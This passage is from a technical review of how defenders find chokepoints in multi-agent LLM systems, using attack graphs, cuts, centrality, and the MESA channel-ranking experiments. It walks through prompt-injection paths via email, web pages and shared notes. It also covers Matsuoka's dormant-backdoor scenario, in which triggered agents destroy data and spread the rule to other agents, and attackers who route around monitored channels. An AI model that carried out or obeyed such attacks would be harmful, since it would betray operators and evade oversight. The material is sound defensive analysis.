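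Gandhi and colleagues take these results as validation, but ATAG could hardly have missed the attacks, because they wrote its rules for those attacks. One rule covers fetching a malicious email, another covers miscategorising an email, and so on through the scenario. The case studies show that the rules fit together correctly, but not that ATAG would find an attack nobody had thought of. The paper's only reply is that analysts can add more rules and that the tool is "semi-automated". That is fair for known attacks, since MulVAL also depends on rules that people wrote. But MulVAL's rule about moving between machines applies to any two machines that can communicate, while a rule about miscategorised email is of little use to a company whose agents write software.

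Rules tied to one scenario can also put the weakness in the wrong place. In the graph for the email application, the attack starts when someone injects text into the orchestrating agent, which takes the user's request. If the company screened everything the user typed to that agent, ATAG would remove the first step and every later one, because they all depend on it. But the attacker's text arrives in an email that the fetching agent collects, so the screening wouldn't catch it.

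A general rule would avoid both problems: if an attacker influences X, and X can send text to Y, the attacker may influence Y. This rule would find all five paths in the example estate. But it would also add a path wherever text can travel, no matter how unlikely the last agent is to act on that text.

ATAG also scores agents and paths. It scores an agent by multiplying its number of interactions with other agents, a rough measure of impact, by the recorded success rates of attacks on its model. If all five agents in the example ran on the same model, planner O would score highest, with four interactions (with A, B, F and K). K would score half as much, with two interactions (from O, and from B through the notes), and so would B. The count leaves out harm, so K would tie with B even though only K can change the software that customers are using.

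To score a path, ATAG multiplies the scores of the conditions that each step needs. Where several steps lead to the same result, it uses the highest score. This treats the success rates as independent probabilities. It also assumes that a published rate measured in one setting holds in another, and GPT-4.1's results in Codex and Cline are a reason to doubt that.

### Permissions spread over several agents

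*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) takes a general approach that doesn't require a list of attacks. It starts from *least privilege*, the long-standing principle that an account should have only the permissions its task requires. Parisel argues that this is not enough for agents, because an agent may also benefit from the permissions of any other agent it can influence. The analysis uses only information about who holds which permissions, so a company can run it before any agent acts.

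Two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource that the other can read, or if they can send each other messages. A meeting through a resource goes one way, from writer to reader. A meeting through messages goes both ways, even if one agent only gives the other orders, because the other agent sends back results that may contain an injection. An agent's *effective autonomy* is everything it is allowed to do, plus everything that the agents it can reach are allowed to do.

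In the example estate, B and K are connected through the notes, and messages connect O with A, B, F and K in both directions. If every connection counts both ways, each agent can reach every other, and all five have the same effective autonomy, namely the whole estate. This two-way rule does reveal a path that the ten arrows miss, in which refund agent F could read planted text in a customer record and return it to O, and O could pass it to K. But the rule also makes the mail agent and the deployment agent look equally powerful, so it doesn't help anyone decide which to protect.

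Parisel therefore adds a threshold. The method arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the company at the root and divisions, departments and individual resources below it. For actions on two different resources, the distance is

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a weight from 1 to 2 for their sensitivity. Two actions in one department are close together, while actions in different divisions are far apart. (Parisel calls this distance a "compositional blast radius", but *blast radius* usually means the total harm that an attacker can reach from a compromised component.) An arrow between two agents that meet goes into the graph only if the largest distance between their relevant actions is at or above a threshold that the security staff choose.

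In one of Parisel's worked examples, one agent requests a release and another decides on it. The requester writes evidence to a queue that the decider reads, and the decider writes its decision to a queue that the requester reads, so they are connected in both directions. The requester can also write a finance report, and the decider can read an engineering deployment policy. The lowest node that contains both finance and engineering is one level below the root, so D is 1. With F at 1.75, the distance from requester to decider is 1.75 × 1/8, or 0.21875. In the other direction, all the resources involved belong to one finance department, and the distance is only about 0.014. Parisel sets the threshold at 0.21875, so the graph includes the arrow from requester to decider but not the one from decider to requester.

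The arrow matters because the approver controls what the requester may do. Parisel's method raises an alarm if an agent can influence its approver, if an approver can influence the agent it approves, or if influence connects areas that company policy keeps apart, such as finance and production. The worked example triggers the first of these alarms. The same problem arises when a release manager approves a deployment based on a summary that K wrote.

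The threshold makes the graph readable, but it is based on how far apart permissions are in the organisation, not on how much harm they can do. When two agents meet through a shared resource, the calculation uses only what the first can write and what the second can read. Suppose B can write only to the notes, and K can read only the notes and some code that belongs to the same department, three levels below the root. The distance is then at most about 0.016, and with Parisel's example threshold the direct arrow from B to K disappears. The calculation leaves out K's power to deploy software, because deploying is a form of writing. Path 5 would lose its most important link for a reason unrelated to whether the attack works.

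Parisel cautions that the arrows are for screening and don't prove that data flows along them or that anyone could carry out the attack. The paper illustrates the method on an invented company, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms a real company would get.

### Agents that act as someone else

SpecterOps, the firm behind BloodHound, has taken a narrower approach based on confirmed identities and permissions. In July 2026 it announced an extension for agents on Microsoft's platforms. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026), written by the firm's head of research and development, describes the extension but gives no figures on how many paths it finds or how many of them work.

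The most important new arrow means "acts as". Suppose an employee builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, and sets it to use the employee's own credentials for other services. A colleague with few permissions who is allowed to use the agent may be able to reach data that only its maker has permission to open, and the service that holds the data receives only the maker's identity. A colleague who can edit the agent can do more, because they can rewrite its instructions while it keeps using the maker's credentials. If the agent doesn't require sign-in, a stranger with the link can use it too.

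The extension also models *blueprints*, templates that each own a group of agent identities. Someone who takes over a blueprint may be able to act as any agent in its group. Other arrows follow automated workflows, where an agent starts one workflow, which starts another, and the last uses its own stored connections. The person who made the original request may play no part in the final decision to allow access. In the example estate, if F used its maker's login instead of a credential limited to customer records, the graph would need arrows from F to everything else its maker can open, as well as F→T1.

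Shamir reports that the extension adds an "acts as" arrow only after confirming that the agent uses an identity other than the user's. It also leaves out several relationships that SpecterOps can't yet collect and check reliably, such as who shares a stored connection. Shamir calls this approach conservative, but Parisel uses "conservative" for the opposite policy of drawing an arrow whenever influence is possible. As a result, BloodHound may miss real attack paths, and Parisel's graph may include some that never work.

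The relationships Shamir lists cover who may use, own or act as an agent, and which workflows and connections the agent depends on. None represents a note that one agent leaves for another to read. If the example company ran its agents on Microsoft's platform, BloodHound might well show that K can reach production deployment, but it wouldn't show that a stranger's web page can reach K through the notes.

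## What makes a component a chokepoint

Once the arrows are in the graph, the defender still has to decide which component to protect first. Analysts measure chokepoints in several ways, which can give different answers. On the example estate, three components tie for first on one measure and planner O ranks first on another, but coding agent K is the best choice if the company can disable only one component.

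The calculations cover the six components the company could protect or disable, namely the five agents and the notes store S. They treat email, the web and the two targets as fixed.

### Blast radius

The *blast radius* of a component is the total weight of the targets that an attacker can reach from it:

blast radius(v) = sum of w(t) over every target t reachable from v

Here w(t) is the harm of target t. An attacker who controls planner O can reach the customer records (harm 6) through F and production deployment (harm 10) through K, so O has a blast radius of 16. Mail agent A and research agent B can both reach O, so each also has a blast radius of 16. K and S each have a blast radius of 10 because they lead only to production deployment, and F has a blast radius of 6 because it leads only to the customer records.

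The tie for the largest blast radius follows from the definition. If X has an arrow to Y, an attacker at X can reach everything reachable from Y, so blast radius never shrinks moving back towards the entry points. Blast radius measures how much harm could follow if a component were compromised, but not whether the attacker needs that component. An attacker who can't influence A may still get in through B.

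Blast radius also counts a target in full, no matter how many uncertain steps an attacker needs to reach it. Suppose again that each influence edge works half the time, independently of the others, and that credentials always work. The expected harm from compromising K is then 10, because K already holds the deployment credential. O scores 8, because an attacker there has to influence F or K first. B scores 7.75, because an attacker there reaches the customer records a quarter of the time and production deployment, through either the planner or the notes, five-eighths of the time. F scores 6, S scores 5, and A scores 4. A therefore ranks last by expected harm, although it tied for first by blast radius.

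### Betweenness

*Betweenness* measures how often a component lies on the shortest paths. For a defender, the relevant paths run from entry points to targets:

betweenness(v) = sum, over every entry point e and target t, of σ(e, t, v) / σ(e, t)

In this formula, σ(e, t) is the number of shortest paths from e to t, and σ(e, t, v) is the number of those that pass through v. The example has two entry points and two targets, which makes four pairs, so the highest possible score is 4.

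There is only one shortest path from email to each target, and it passes through O. The same is true from the web to the customer records. Two shortest paths tie from the web to production deployment, one through O and one through the notes, so O gets half a point for that pair and 3.5 in total. A, B, F and K each score 2, and S scores 0.5.

These scores weight the customer records and production deployment equally. If we instead weight each pair by the harm of its target, O still leads with 27 out of 32, but K moves into second place with 20. A and B each have 16, F has 12 and S has 5.

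An attacker may be able to avoid a component with a high score, because betweenness ignores every path that is even one step longer than the shortest. Suppose the company added a program that tidied the notes before K read them. The route through the notes would become one step longer, so O would score the maximum of 4 and S would score 0, even though an attacker could still use the notes to get around O.

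### Dominators

A *dominator* of a target is a component that every path from the entry points to that target passes through. An analyst can test for one by deleting the component and checking whether the target is still reachable.

O and F both dominate the customer records. Only K dominates production deployment, because web→B→S→K→T2 avoids the planner. No component dominates both targets.

The result depends on which entry points the analyst includes. A and O would dominate both targets if attackers could use only email, and B would if they could use only the web. A component can also lose its dominance when someone adds a connection. If F began reading customers' support tickets directly, a stranger could reach the customer records without going through O, and only F would still dominate those records.

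The same deletion test shows how much harm remains reachable without each component:

| Component | Blast radius | Betweenness (out of 4) | Dominates | Harm still reachable if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 16 | 3.5 | Customer records | 10 |
| K | 10 | 2 | Production deployment | 6 |
| A | 16 | 2 | Neither | 16 |
| B | 16 | 2 | Neither | 16 |
| F | 6 | 2 | Customer records | 10 |
| S | 10 | 0.5 | Neither | 16 |

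Removing O blocks four of the five paths, but the fifth leads to the worse target. Removing K blocks only three paths, but the customer records are then the only target within reach. Removing A or B alone achieves nothing by this measure, despite their large blast radius, because an attacker can still reach each target through the other component.

### Minimum cuts

To protect both targets, the company has to remove more than one component. A *cut* is a set of components whose removal leaves no path from any entry point to any target. A *minimum cut* is the smallest such set, or the one that takes the least total effort to remove if some components are harder to remove than others.

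A cut must contain at least one component from each of the five paths. The five pairs that do this are {A, B}, {O, B}, {O, S}, {O, K} and {F, K}. Putting back either member of a pair reopens a path. Every other cut contains one of these pairs.

Picking the components with the highest scores may not produce a cut. O has the highest betweenness, and A, B, F and K tie for second. Removing O leaves only path 5, which runs through the notes. Also removing B, S or K blocks that path, but removing A or F does not. It is better to recalculate the scores after removing O and then choose the next component.

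*Menger's theorem*, which Karl Menger proved in 1927, gives a way to check that two is the smallest possible number. In its simplest form, the smallest number of nodes that separates one part of a graph from another equals the largest number of paths between them that have no node in common. The example has two such paths:

- email→A→O→F→T1
- web→B→S→K→T2

Removing one component can't block both paths, so every cut needs at least two. {A, B} is a cut of that size, so the minimum is two. A cut of size two must include one component from each path, which leaves nine pairs to check. Five of them work. {A, K} fails because an attacker can still go from the web through B, O and F to the customer records.

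On a large graph, a program can find a minimum cut quickly by treating it as a flow problem. It replaces each component with two nodes, "in" and "out", joined by an arrow with a capacity of 1, and gives all the original arrows unlimited capacity. It then adds a source that feeds the entry points and a sink that drains the targets, and calculates the maximum flow between them. Only the arrows inside components limit the flow, so the arrows that form the bottleneck show which components to remove. If each capacity is set to the effort needed to disable that component, the same method finds the cut that takes the least total effort.

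The program sends flow along one path at a time and can reroute it later. Suppose it first uses web→B→O→F→T1. Flow from email then reaches O, which is already full. The program can reroute the flow from B through the notes to K, which frees O for the flow from email. The result is the two separate paths above, with a total flow of 2. When each component has a capacity of 1, each search of the graph adds one unit of flow, except the last, which finds no further path. The number of searches is therefore at most one more than the number of components, so the work stays manageable even with thousands of components.

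A cut of the plain graph also works in a logical attack graph, but it may be larger than necessary. For example, if deploying to production requires a signature that the attacker can't get, only the customer records still need protection, and removing either O or F is enough to protect them.

### When one fix blocks several steps

The flow method relies on each removal affecting only one place in the graph, but many real fixes affect several. A software update, for example, can fix the same vulnerability on every machine that has it. In the example, requiring a person to approve every use of a credential would block both F→T1 and K→T2, provided the attacker can't fool the person. That one rule would protect both targets, whereas the company would otherwise have to disable two components. Because two paths can share a fix without sharing a component, the number of separate paths no longer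 gives the smallest number of fixes needed.

Jha and colleagues analysed this version of the problem by labelling each edge of an attack graph with the kind of attack it uses. They call a set of attacks *critical* if the intruder can't reach the goal without using at least one of them. To check whether a list of proposed fixes is enough to stop the intruder, a program deletes every edge the fixes block and tests whether the goal is still reachable. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

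Finding the smallest set is much harder. With 30 possible fixes there are over a billion combinations, and each additional fix doubles the number. Jha and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

They relate the problem to the *minimum hitting set* problem, which asks for the smallest set that contains at least one member of every set in a collection. Each successful path uses some set of attacks, and a critical set must include at least one attack from each of these sets. They showed that a method for solving either problem could also solve the other with little extra work. A small attack graph can represent a huge collection of sets, which can make the problem harder. For example, if a path has n consecutive stages, and at each stage the intruder can either use a particular attack or skip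 it, the graph has only a few nodes per stage but represents 2ⁿ different sets.

The answer is still sometimes obvious. In the paper's small example network, the intruder could succeed without one of the four kinds of attack but needed the other three, so preventing any one of those three everywhere would have stopped the intruder.

For harder cases, Jha and colleagues propose a greedy method. It picks the attack that appears in the most sets, deletes all the edges with that label, and repeats until the intruder has no path left. They proved that the result is at most H(d) times as large as the smallest possible set, where

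H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d

and d is the largest number of sets that any one attack appears in. If each component in the example estate counts as an attack, O appears in four of the five paths. The greedy method takes O first and finishes with B, S or K, which is a minimum cut. Since H(4) is about 2.08, the proof alone would have allowed as many as four components.

H(d) grows slowly, reaching only about 14.4 when d is a million. But the number of sets can double with each stage added to the graph, so on a large graph the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. The method also needs a quick way to count the sets that contain each attack. Jha and colleagues report that the counting takes time proportional to the size of the graph, provided the graph has no loops and no path uses the same attack twice. They can usually meet the second condition by treating the same exploit on two machines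 as two attacks.

A software update that fixes both machines then covers two attacks, so they add a second step. After finding a small critical set of attacks, they look for the smallest set of fixes that prevents all of them, which is another hitting set problem. Doing the two steps in this order can miss the best answer. If the first step selects the injections into A and B, the second may produce one filter for email and another for web pages, even though the approval rule alone would have protected both targets.

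### Ranking components by centrality

Because the best set of protections can be hard to find, some researchers rank components by how central they are and protect the highest-ranked ones. Nguyen, Hertzberg and Teixeira (2026) tested this approach in *Centrality-based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems*, using networked systems like those that run a power grid or water supply. The defender can monitor only a few parts of the network. The attacker then chooses where to insert false data to do as much damage as possible without setting off an alarm. To find the best places to monitor, the defender has to consider every set of parts the attacker might choose.

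Nguyen and colleagues compared this with monitoring the best-connected or most central parts. On randomly generated networks, the simpler method was much faster, and they considered its loss of performance acceptable. The result supports centrality as a shortcut, but influence in their model runs both ways along each connection. In an agent estate, an agent that reads a web page usually can't change it.

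*Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026) connects an ordinary coding agent to a graph database during a penetration test, an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses. The database stores weaknesses, attack steps, credentials and machines, and the links between them. Dos Santos tested this setup on an invented company network with 48 nodes and 50 edges, and used betweenness to rank what the company should fix first.

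| Area to fix | Betweenness |
|---|---|
| Administrator sign-in with certificates | 54.5 |
| Rights to copy the directory's secrets | 50.0 |
| Rules for issuing certificates | 47.5 |
| Weak passwords | 42.0 |
| Trust between the two halves of the network | 31.0 |

Dos Santos concludes that fixing the top two areas would break more attack chains than fixing any single point of entry. This is plausible, since the network had several ways in that led to the same later steps. But the betweenness scores cover all pairs of nodes, not just pairs of an entry point and a target, which favours nodes in the middle of a long chain. In a simple line of eight nodes, removing any of the six inner nodes breaks the line, yet the middle two score 12 and the outer two of those six score only 6. The main attack path in the test also had eight nodes, and its scores rose from 16.0 at the first to 54.5 at the fourth,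 then fell to 12.0 at the seventh. At least part of the ranking therefore reflects position in the chain. Deleting each step in turn would have shown which ones the attacker could do without.

The all-pairs version also ranks the example estate's components slightly differently. O still leads, with 14, but B now scores 6 and A scores 5. B gains its extra point from the pair "web to notes", although the notes aren't a target.

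Each weakness in dos Santos's database links to evidence. When the agent runs a tool, a separate script saves the output and computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Each weakness also has a confidence level and a status. In the test, eight of the ten weaknesses were confirmed, one needed review and one had been rejected. The system ignores unconfirmed weaknesses when it calculates how serious an attack chain is. But the published query for the betweenness ranking doesn't exclude them, so a rejected weakness could still affect the ranking if it was linked to an attack step.

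A hash can show that the evidence hasn't changed since the script saved it, but not that the agent interpreted it correctly. The test couldn't show that either, because dos Santos wrote the network data himself instead of having an agent discover it. He presents the figures as an illustration from a single run.

### A cut-set analysis of a dormant attack

Besides components, cuts can consist of conditions that an attack needs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) analyses an attack named after "Order 66", the *Star Wars* command that turns an army against those it had protected. Many agents carry a hidden harmful rule and behave normally until a later message activates it. They then use their ordinary permissions to destroy data on a large scale.

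The attack can reach a large population of agents in three ways:

| Path family | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Planted before release | A widely used model or add-on that contains the rule, and a way to broadcast the trigger |
| Planted after release | A way to write the rule into agents' memory or settings, and a way to broadcast the trigger |
| Worm | Infected agents that pass the rule or the trigger on to others |

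All three also need the same six conditions. The rule must be present, survive until it is needed, and receive its trigger. The agent must have the authority to act, and that authority must extend to something valuable. Detection and recovery must fail to prevent widespread or lasting damage.

Every path needs all six, so each is a dominator in graph terms, and preventing any one of them is a cut. A defender who can't guarantee any of the six has two other minimal cuts. One blocks both the broadcast of triggers and the spread between agents. The other blocks planting before release, planting after release, and the spread between agents. Matsuoka proves there are no others by checking what happens without each member. For example, a company that scans every model and add-on before installing it, and stops its agents from infecting one another, is still exposed to a rule that someone later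 writes into shared memory.

Matsuoka also points out that defenders can't enforce every theoretically possible cut. Ensuring that no harmful rule is present would require checking the model's weights, memory and all its add-ons for hidden meanings, which current methods can't do reliably. Preventing a rule from surviving or activating runs into the same problem. Limits on authority are easier to enforce, because a separate program can refuse a forbidden action no matter why the agent requested it. Backups that the agents can't alter or delete limit lasting damage, although they don't prevent the first deletion. These controls work only if every action has to pass through them. A list of permissions in the agent's own instructions isn't enough, because the compromised model interprets it.

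A single condition in this analysis may cover many components. "The agent has the authority to act" could refer to thousands of permissions held by thousands of agents. Cutting that condition is practical if the permissions all go through one gate that the company controls, but otherwise it is a very large project. The example estate has no single dominator for both targets partly because its graph shows individual components, whereas each of Matsuoka's conditions covers a whole population of them.

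A minimal cut also needs every component in it, so one failed control can reopen a path. In Matsuoka's example of a well-protected fleet, at least two independently enforced controls block each path. The example estate could get similar protection by combining the cuts {A, B} and {F, K}. Every path would then cross two protected components, and both targets would stay safe if any one of them failed.

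Blocking the spread between agents doesn't require stopping every infected message. Matsuoka illustrates this with two groups of agents, one well connected and one more isolated, using invented numbers. Each infected agent in the connected group infects an average of 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the isolated group before someone removes it. Each infected agent in the isolated group infects 0.45 in its own group and 0.55 in the connected one. Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone, since both 0.75 and 0.45 are below 1. Together they can. If a and d are the rates within the groups, both below 1, and b and c are the rates between them, an outbreak tends to grow when

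b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

Here the left side is 0.22 and the right side is about 0.14. Halving the rate from the connected group to the isolated one would lower the left side to 0.11, and outbreaks would tend to die out. The chokepoint in this case is the connection between the two groups, and making it less reliable is enough to have this effect.

The paper reports no new experiments. Researchers have demonstrated the individual parts of the attack, but as of 5 August 2026 Matsuoka had found no public record of anyone carrying out the whole chain.

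### Criticality and exposure

A component's *criticality* is how bad the result is if an attacker compromises it, and its *exposure* is how easily an attacker can do so. Blast radius measures criticality. A simple measure of exposure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds along the easiest route. If every influence edge again works half the time, this chance is 1/2 for A and B, which read outside text directly. It is also 1/2 for S, because an attacker who influences B can have it write a note. The chance is 1/4 for O and K, and 1/8 for F.

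Multiplying the two numbers into one risk score would underrate K, even though removing K protects more than removing any other single component. A and B would score 8 each, S 5, O 4, K 2.5 and F 0.75, which puts K fifth out of six. The score is wrong partly because it counts A's full blast radius of 16 but ignores that the attacker still has to get from A to the targets. It also doesn't account for whether the attacker has another route.

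Dos Santos's severity score has a similar difficulty. It starts with a standard rating of the weakness, then adds 2 points if a path leads from it to a critical asset and up to 0.6 for each risky step on the way. One weakness scores 11.0 on a four-step path and 11.3 on a five-step path, even though the longer path gives the attack one more chance to fail. The rating for the trust between the two halves of the network rises from "medium" to "critical" because it is two steps from a critical asset, but in dos Santos's account the attacker uses that trust only after taking over the first half. Its criticality may well be high, but its exposure on that route depends on all the earlier steps.

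Matsuoka imagines the same hidden rule in three settings. In a chat program with no tools, the rule may become active, but it can only produce misleading text or persuade a user to reveal something. In an isolated agent with a disposable workspace, it can destroy the workspace, which the operator then restores. In a network of agents that share memory, credentials and broad permissions, it could cause the full disaster. The agent is equally compromised in each case, but the harm depends on what it can reach.

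The distinction also helps a defender choose the right kind of fix. Screening the web pages that B reads would lower B's exposure, and K's through the notes, but an attacker who compromised K could still do just as much damage. Limiting K's credential to a test system would lower K's criticality whichever route the attacker took, including routes missing from the graph.

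## Whether harm concentrates in a few components, and whether they can be found in advance

Coding agent K is the best single component to protect in the example estate, but only because of the arrows and harm values chosen for that example. In an actual estate, looking for chokepoints is useful only if a few components account for much of the possible harm and a defender can recognise them before an attack. If every component mattered about equally, protecting one chosen at random would work about as well.

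Security vendors tend to assume that harm concentrates. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) argues that MCP "concentrates risk" because every agent that trusts a shared server inherits that server's behaviour. This is plausible, but CrowdStrike gives no measurements. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the damage depends on where false information enters a group of agents, and tested whether a defender could have predicted it.

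### Ranking channels without attack data

A *channel* is a one-way connection that carries messages from one agent to another, such as A→O in the example estate. Li and colleagues assume that the defender knows which channels exist and can run the system on some ordinary tasks, but has no record of attacks on it. The defender must rank the channels by criticality, which here means the damage false content would do if it entered there, and not by exposure. The defender then protects as many of the top-ranked channels as the budget allows. With 14 channels and a budget of 20%, for example, the defender protects three, because the method rounds up.

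Li and colleagues considered eleven measurements and kept eight. Six of the eleven use only the graph, and the other five depend on what the agents do with the messages.

| Measurement | What it captures | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | Share of shortest paths that use the channel | Yes |
| Information bottleneck | Lack of a short way around the channel | Yes |
| Bridge | No way around the channel at all | Yes |
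| Endpoint centrality | Connections of the busier of the two agents | Yes |
| Sender's out-degree | Number of channels leaving the sender | Yes |
| Receiver's in-degree | Number of channels arriving at the receiver | Yes |
| Ablation | Drop in correct answers after removing the channel | Yes |
| Masking | Drop in correct answers after replacing its messages with empty filler | Yes |
| Non-recoverability | Whether the receiver lacks the same information elsewhere | No |
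| Response sensitivity | Change in the receiver's next reply after masking | No |
| Consequence proximity | Closeness of the receiver to the final decision | No |

Non-recoverability failed because it mostly reflected how many other messages the receiver had. The other two rejected measurements were valid, but adding response sensitivity to the ranking raised the share of successful attacks covered by only 0.3 percentage points, and adding closeness to the final decision lowered it by 4.4. The second result is a reason not to assume that the last channels before a decision matter most.

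To combine the eight measurements, the method, MESA, ranks the channels on each one, scales the ranks from 0 to 1, and takes the average:

MESA(e) = (r₁(e) + r₂(e) + … + r₈(e)) / 8

Here r₁(e) to r₈(e) are the ranks of channel e. The bridge measurement is already 0 or 1, so it needs no ranking. The method reverses the endpoint, sender and receiver ranks, on the assumption that well-connected agents have more chances to check the messages they receive. All eight count equally, so the six graph measurements can outweigh the two probes (ablation and masking). But a measurement that gives every channel the same value can't change the order. In a ring, every channel has the same position, so only the probes can distinguish between them. In a chain of five agents, betweenness is the only graph measurement that differs between channels.

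Li and colleagues also trained a model to choose the weights from attack results. On layouts and language models left out of its training, it ranked channels slightly worse than equal weights did, so they kept the simple average. A defender can therefore use MESA without attack data. Li and colleagues did use attack data to design it, though. They dropped two measurements after checking them against attacks on the customer-service system, where MESA later did best.

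### Corrupting one channel at a time

To find out which channels actually mattered, Li and colleagues ran each task normally, then ran it again with one channel's messages replaced by relevant but false information written by a language model. The other agents operated as usual and could ignore the false information, pass it on or make it worse. An attack counted as successful if the system answered correctly in the normal run and wrongly in the attacked one. The study took about 240,000 task runs, including the probes and the defence trials.

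It covered eight layouts with five to seven agents and between 4 and about 22 channels. Six were common designs: a chain, a ring, a hub with spokes, a hierarchy, a mesh in which every agent talks to every other, and a hybrid. The other two were random graphs. All agents in a run used the same model, one of five open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the customer service scenario, five agents decided whether to approve refunds, exchanges and repairs in 20 invented cases, and each saw only the records its role required. In the software engineering scenario, five agents with different roles solved 50 programming problems. In the debate scenario, identical agents discussed 75 mathematics and common-sense questions.

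Attacks on customer service succeeded about 35% of the time on average in the chain and about 10% in the mesh. In debates, the average was at most about 7%. A supervisor deciding on a refund may have only one source for the purchase date, but every debater has the original question and can notice when a message doesn't fit it.

In customer service, the top 20% of channels accounted for 59% of the successful attacks. Some of this concentration is luck, because sorting channels by measured results puts the luckiest first. If ten channels all had the same true success rate of 20% and each went through 20 tasks, the two with the most successes would still account for roughly 30% of the total. The measured 59% is well above that, so the concentration in customer service is probably real.

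### Position in the graph barely beat chance

To test whether a defender could have found those channels, Li and colleagues measured the share of all successful attacks that entered through the channels each ranking selected. They ran the probes on one half of the tasks and counted attacks on the other half, then swapped the halves. The customer-service results cover three models and five layouts (all the common designs except the mesh).

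| How the defender chose channels | Attacks covered, 10% budget | Attacks covered, 20% budget |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| Graph measurements only | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| MESA | 33.9% | 42.9% |

An *oracle*, which ranks channels by the actual attack results, covered 39.6% at the 10% budget. MESA therefore achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement over random choice.

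The task was smaller than the percentages suggest. These five layouts have only 4 to 14 channels each, so a 10% budget allows two channels in one layout and one in each of the others. That averages about 16% of the channels, which is why random choice covered more than 10% of the attacks. In the chain and the ring, the 10% and 20% budgets yield the same single channel. MESA was therefore good at picking the one or two most important channels from a short list, but nobody has shown that it could pick the fifty most important from five hundred.

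The graph measurements beat random choice by only 1.4 points at the smaller budget and 2.9 at the larger one. Nearly all of the gain over random choice came from the two probes. With trained weights, the probes alone scored 0.641 at ranking channels, about the same as all eight measurements together (0.630). The six graph measurements alone scored 0.473, and a random order scores about 0.5.

This is a problem for anyone who ranks components by betweenness alone. It is weaker evidence about dominators and minimum cuts, which Li and colleagues didn't test. Those methods start from named targets, whereas the six graph measurements don't account for how much harm lies at the end of a path. But a dominator test would also have had trouble in some of these systems. In a chain, every path from the first agent to the last uses all four channels, so the test can't distinguish between them without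 information about what the agents do with the messages.

It isn't surprising that the probes predicted the attacks, because masking is a mild version of the same intervention. It replaces a message with nothing useful instead of something false. Masking may not save computation either, since with N channels the two probes require 2N extra runs of each task, while corrupting every channel once requires N. A defender with a safe test copy of the system could run the corruption test instead, but unlike the probes, that test requires guessing what an attacker would write.

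A more serious difficulty is that both probes measure how much the system relies on the information in a channel, and prompt injection doesn't need that reliance. In the example estate, coding agent K might work just as well with every note in the shared store S blanked out, in which case masking would rank the notes as unimportant. But a note containing an instruction could still lead K to deploy an attacker's code. Li and colleagues' attacks inserted false information rather than new instructions, so their results don't show whether MESA would find such a channel. Li and colleagues also point out that MESA doesn't rank memory retrieval or tool outputs, and suggest separate defences for them.

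MESA did poorly where agents could check one another. In software engineering, where every agent had the specification of the program they were writing and could compare suspicious messages with it, MESA covered only 1.2 points more attacks than random choice at either budget. The oracle did much better. Some of its lead was luck, but the channels still seem to have differed in importance, and MESA didn't identify the ones that mattered. On the two random graphs, which offered many alternative routes, MESA's scores had an average correlation of only 0.19 with attack success, and for four of the five models the correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

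### Defending the highest-ranked channels

An attack counts as covered if the defender was monitoring the right channel, whether or not that would have stopped it. To test whether monitoring would help, Li and colleagues put a detector on the selected channels. It compared the claims in each message with the receiver's evidence from other sources and replaced unsupported messages with a neutral placeholder. The test covered customer service, with two models and five layouts.

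| Channels watched | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without an attack | Detector calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 14.0% | 97.4% | 2,925 |
| MESA's top 20% | 32.2% | 93.3% | 3,105 |
| Random 40% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 5,944 |
| MESA's top 40% | 33.1% | 92.0% | 6,008 |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% | 13,990 |

Watching MESA's top 20% prevented nearly as many attacks as watching everything, with less than a quarter of the detector calls. Even full coverage stopped only about a third of attacks, so better placement couldn't make up for the detector's weaknesses. The exact gain is also uncertain because it comes from only ten combinations of model and layout. The 95% confidence interval for MESA's 32.2% runs from 21.0% to 44.2%, and for random placement from 0.1% to 29.4%.

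Accuracy was about four points lower with MESA's placement than with random placement at the same budget. The detector wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless messages in both cases. The difference probably arises because MESA selects the channels the system relies on most, where losing a good message does the most damage.

An attacker can use the ranking too. When Li and colleagues corrupted the two highest-ranked channels in customer service, attacks succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 35% for two random channels and about 26% for the two lowest-ranked. Choosing channels by rank no longer gave an advantage when five were corrupted, partly because two of the layouts have five channels or fewer. Li and colleagues conclude that an organisation should treat its ranking as sensitive information.

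The defender then protected two channels while the attacker corrupted three. An attacker who knew the ranking and targeted the top three succeeded only 7% to 20% of the time, because two of those channels were protected. An attacker who also knew which two the defender was protecting targeted the next three instead, and succeeded up to 97% of the time. The mesh and hybrid layouts held up much better, with attack success rates of about 7% and 14%.

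The defender can make the choice harder to guess by randomly selecting two of the top four channels to protect before each run. In the three most fragile layouts, this lowered the better-informed attacker's success rate from 58.3% to 47.8% but raised the other attacker's rate from 9.2% to 12.8%. That trade is reasonable if the defender expects someone to work out which channels are protected, but a 47.8% success rate is still a serious problem.

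All these tests let the attacker corrupt any channel. Li and colleagues also sorted the channels by how hard they would be to reach. Internal channels, such as a supervisor's messages, were often the most damaging, and attacks through them succeeded about 70% of the time in the ring. To control them, an attacker would have to compromise an internal agent or intercept its messages. Attacks through channels that carried ordinary user input or records that users could edit succeeded 5% to 18% of the time. The records were more dangerous than the user input because other agents treated database reports as facts and were more sceptical of what customers said.

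When the attacker could use only reachable channels, protecting the top-ranked one reduced attack success from 16.3% to 10.4% in the hub and from 5% to 3% in the chain. It made no difference in the hybrid, ring or mesh, where success was already 4% or 5%. Much of MESA's benefit is therefore against attackers who are already inside. Prompt injection may make getting inside easier than it sounds, because a stranger's email that takes control of planner O in the example estate also gives the stranger the internal channel O→K.

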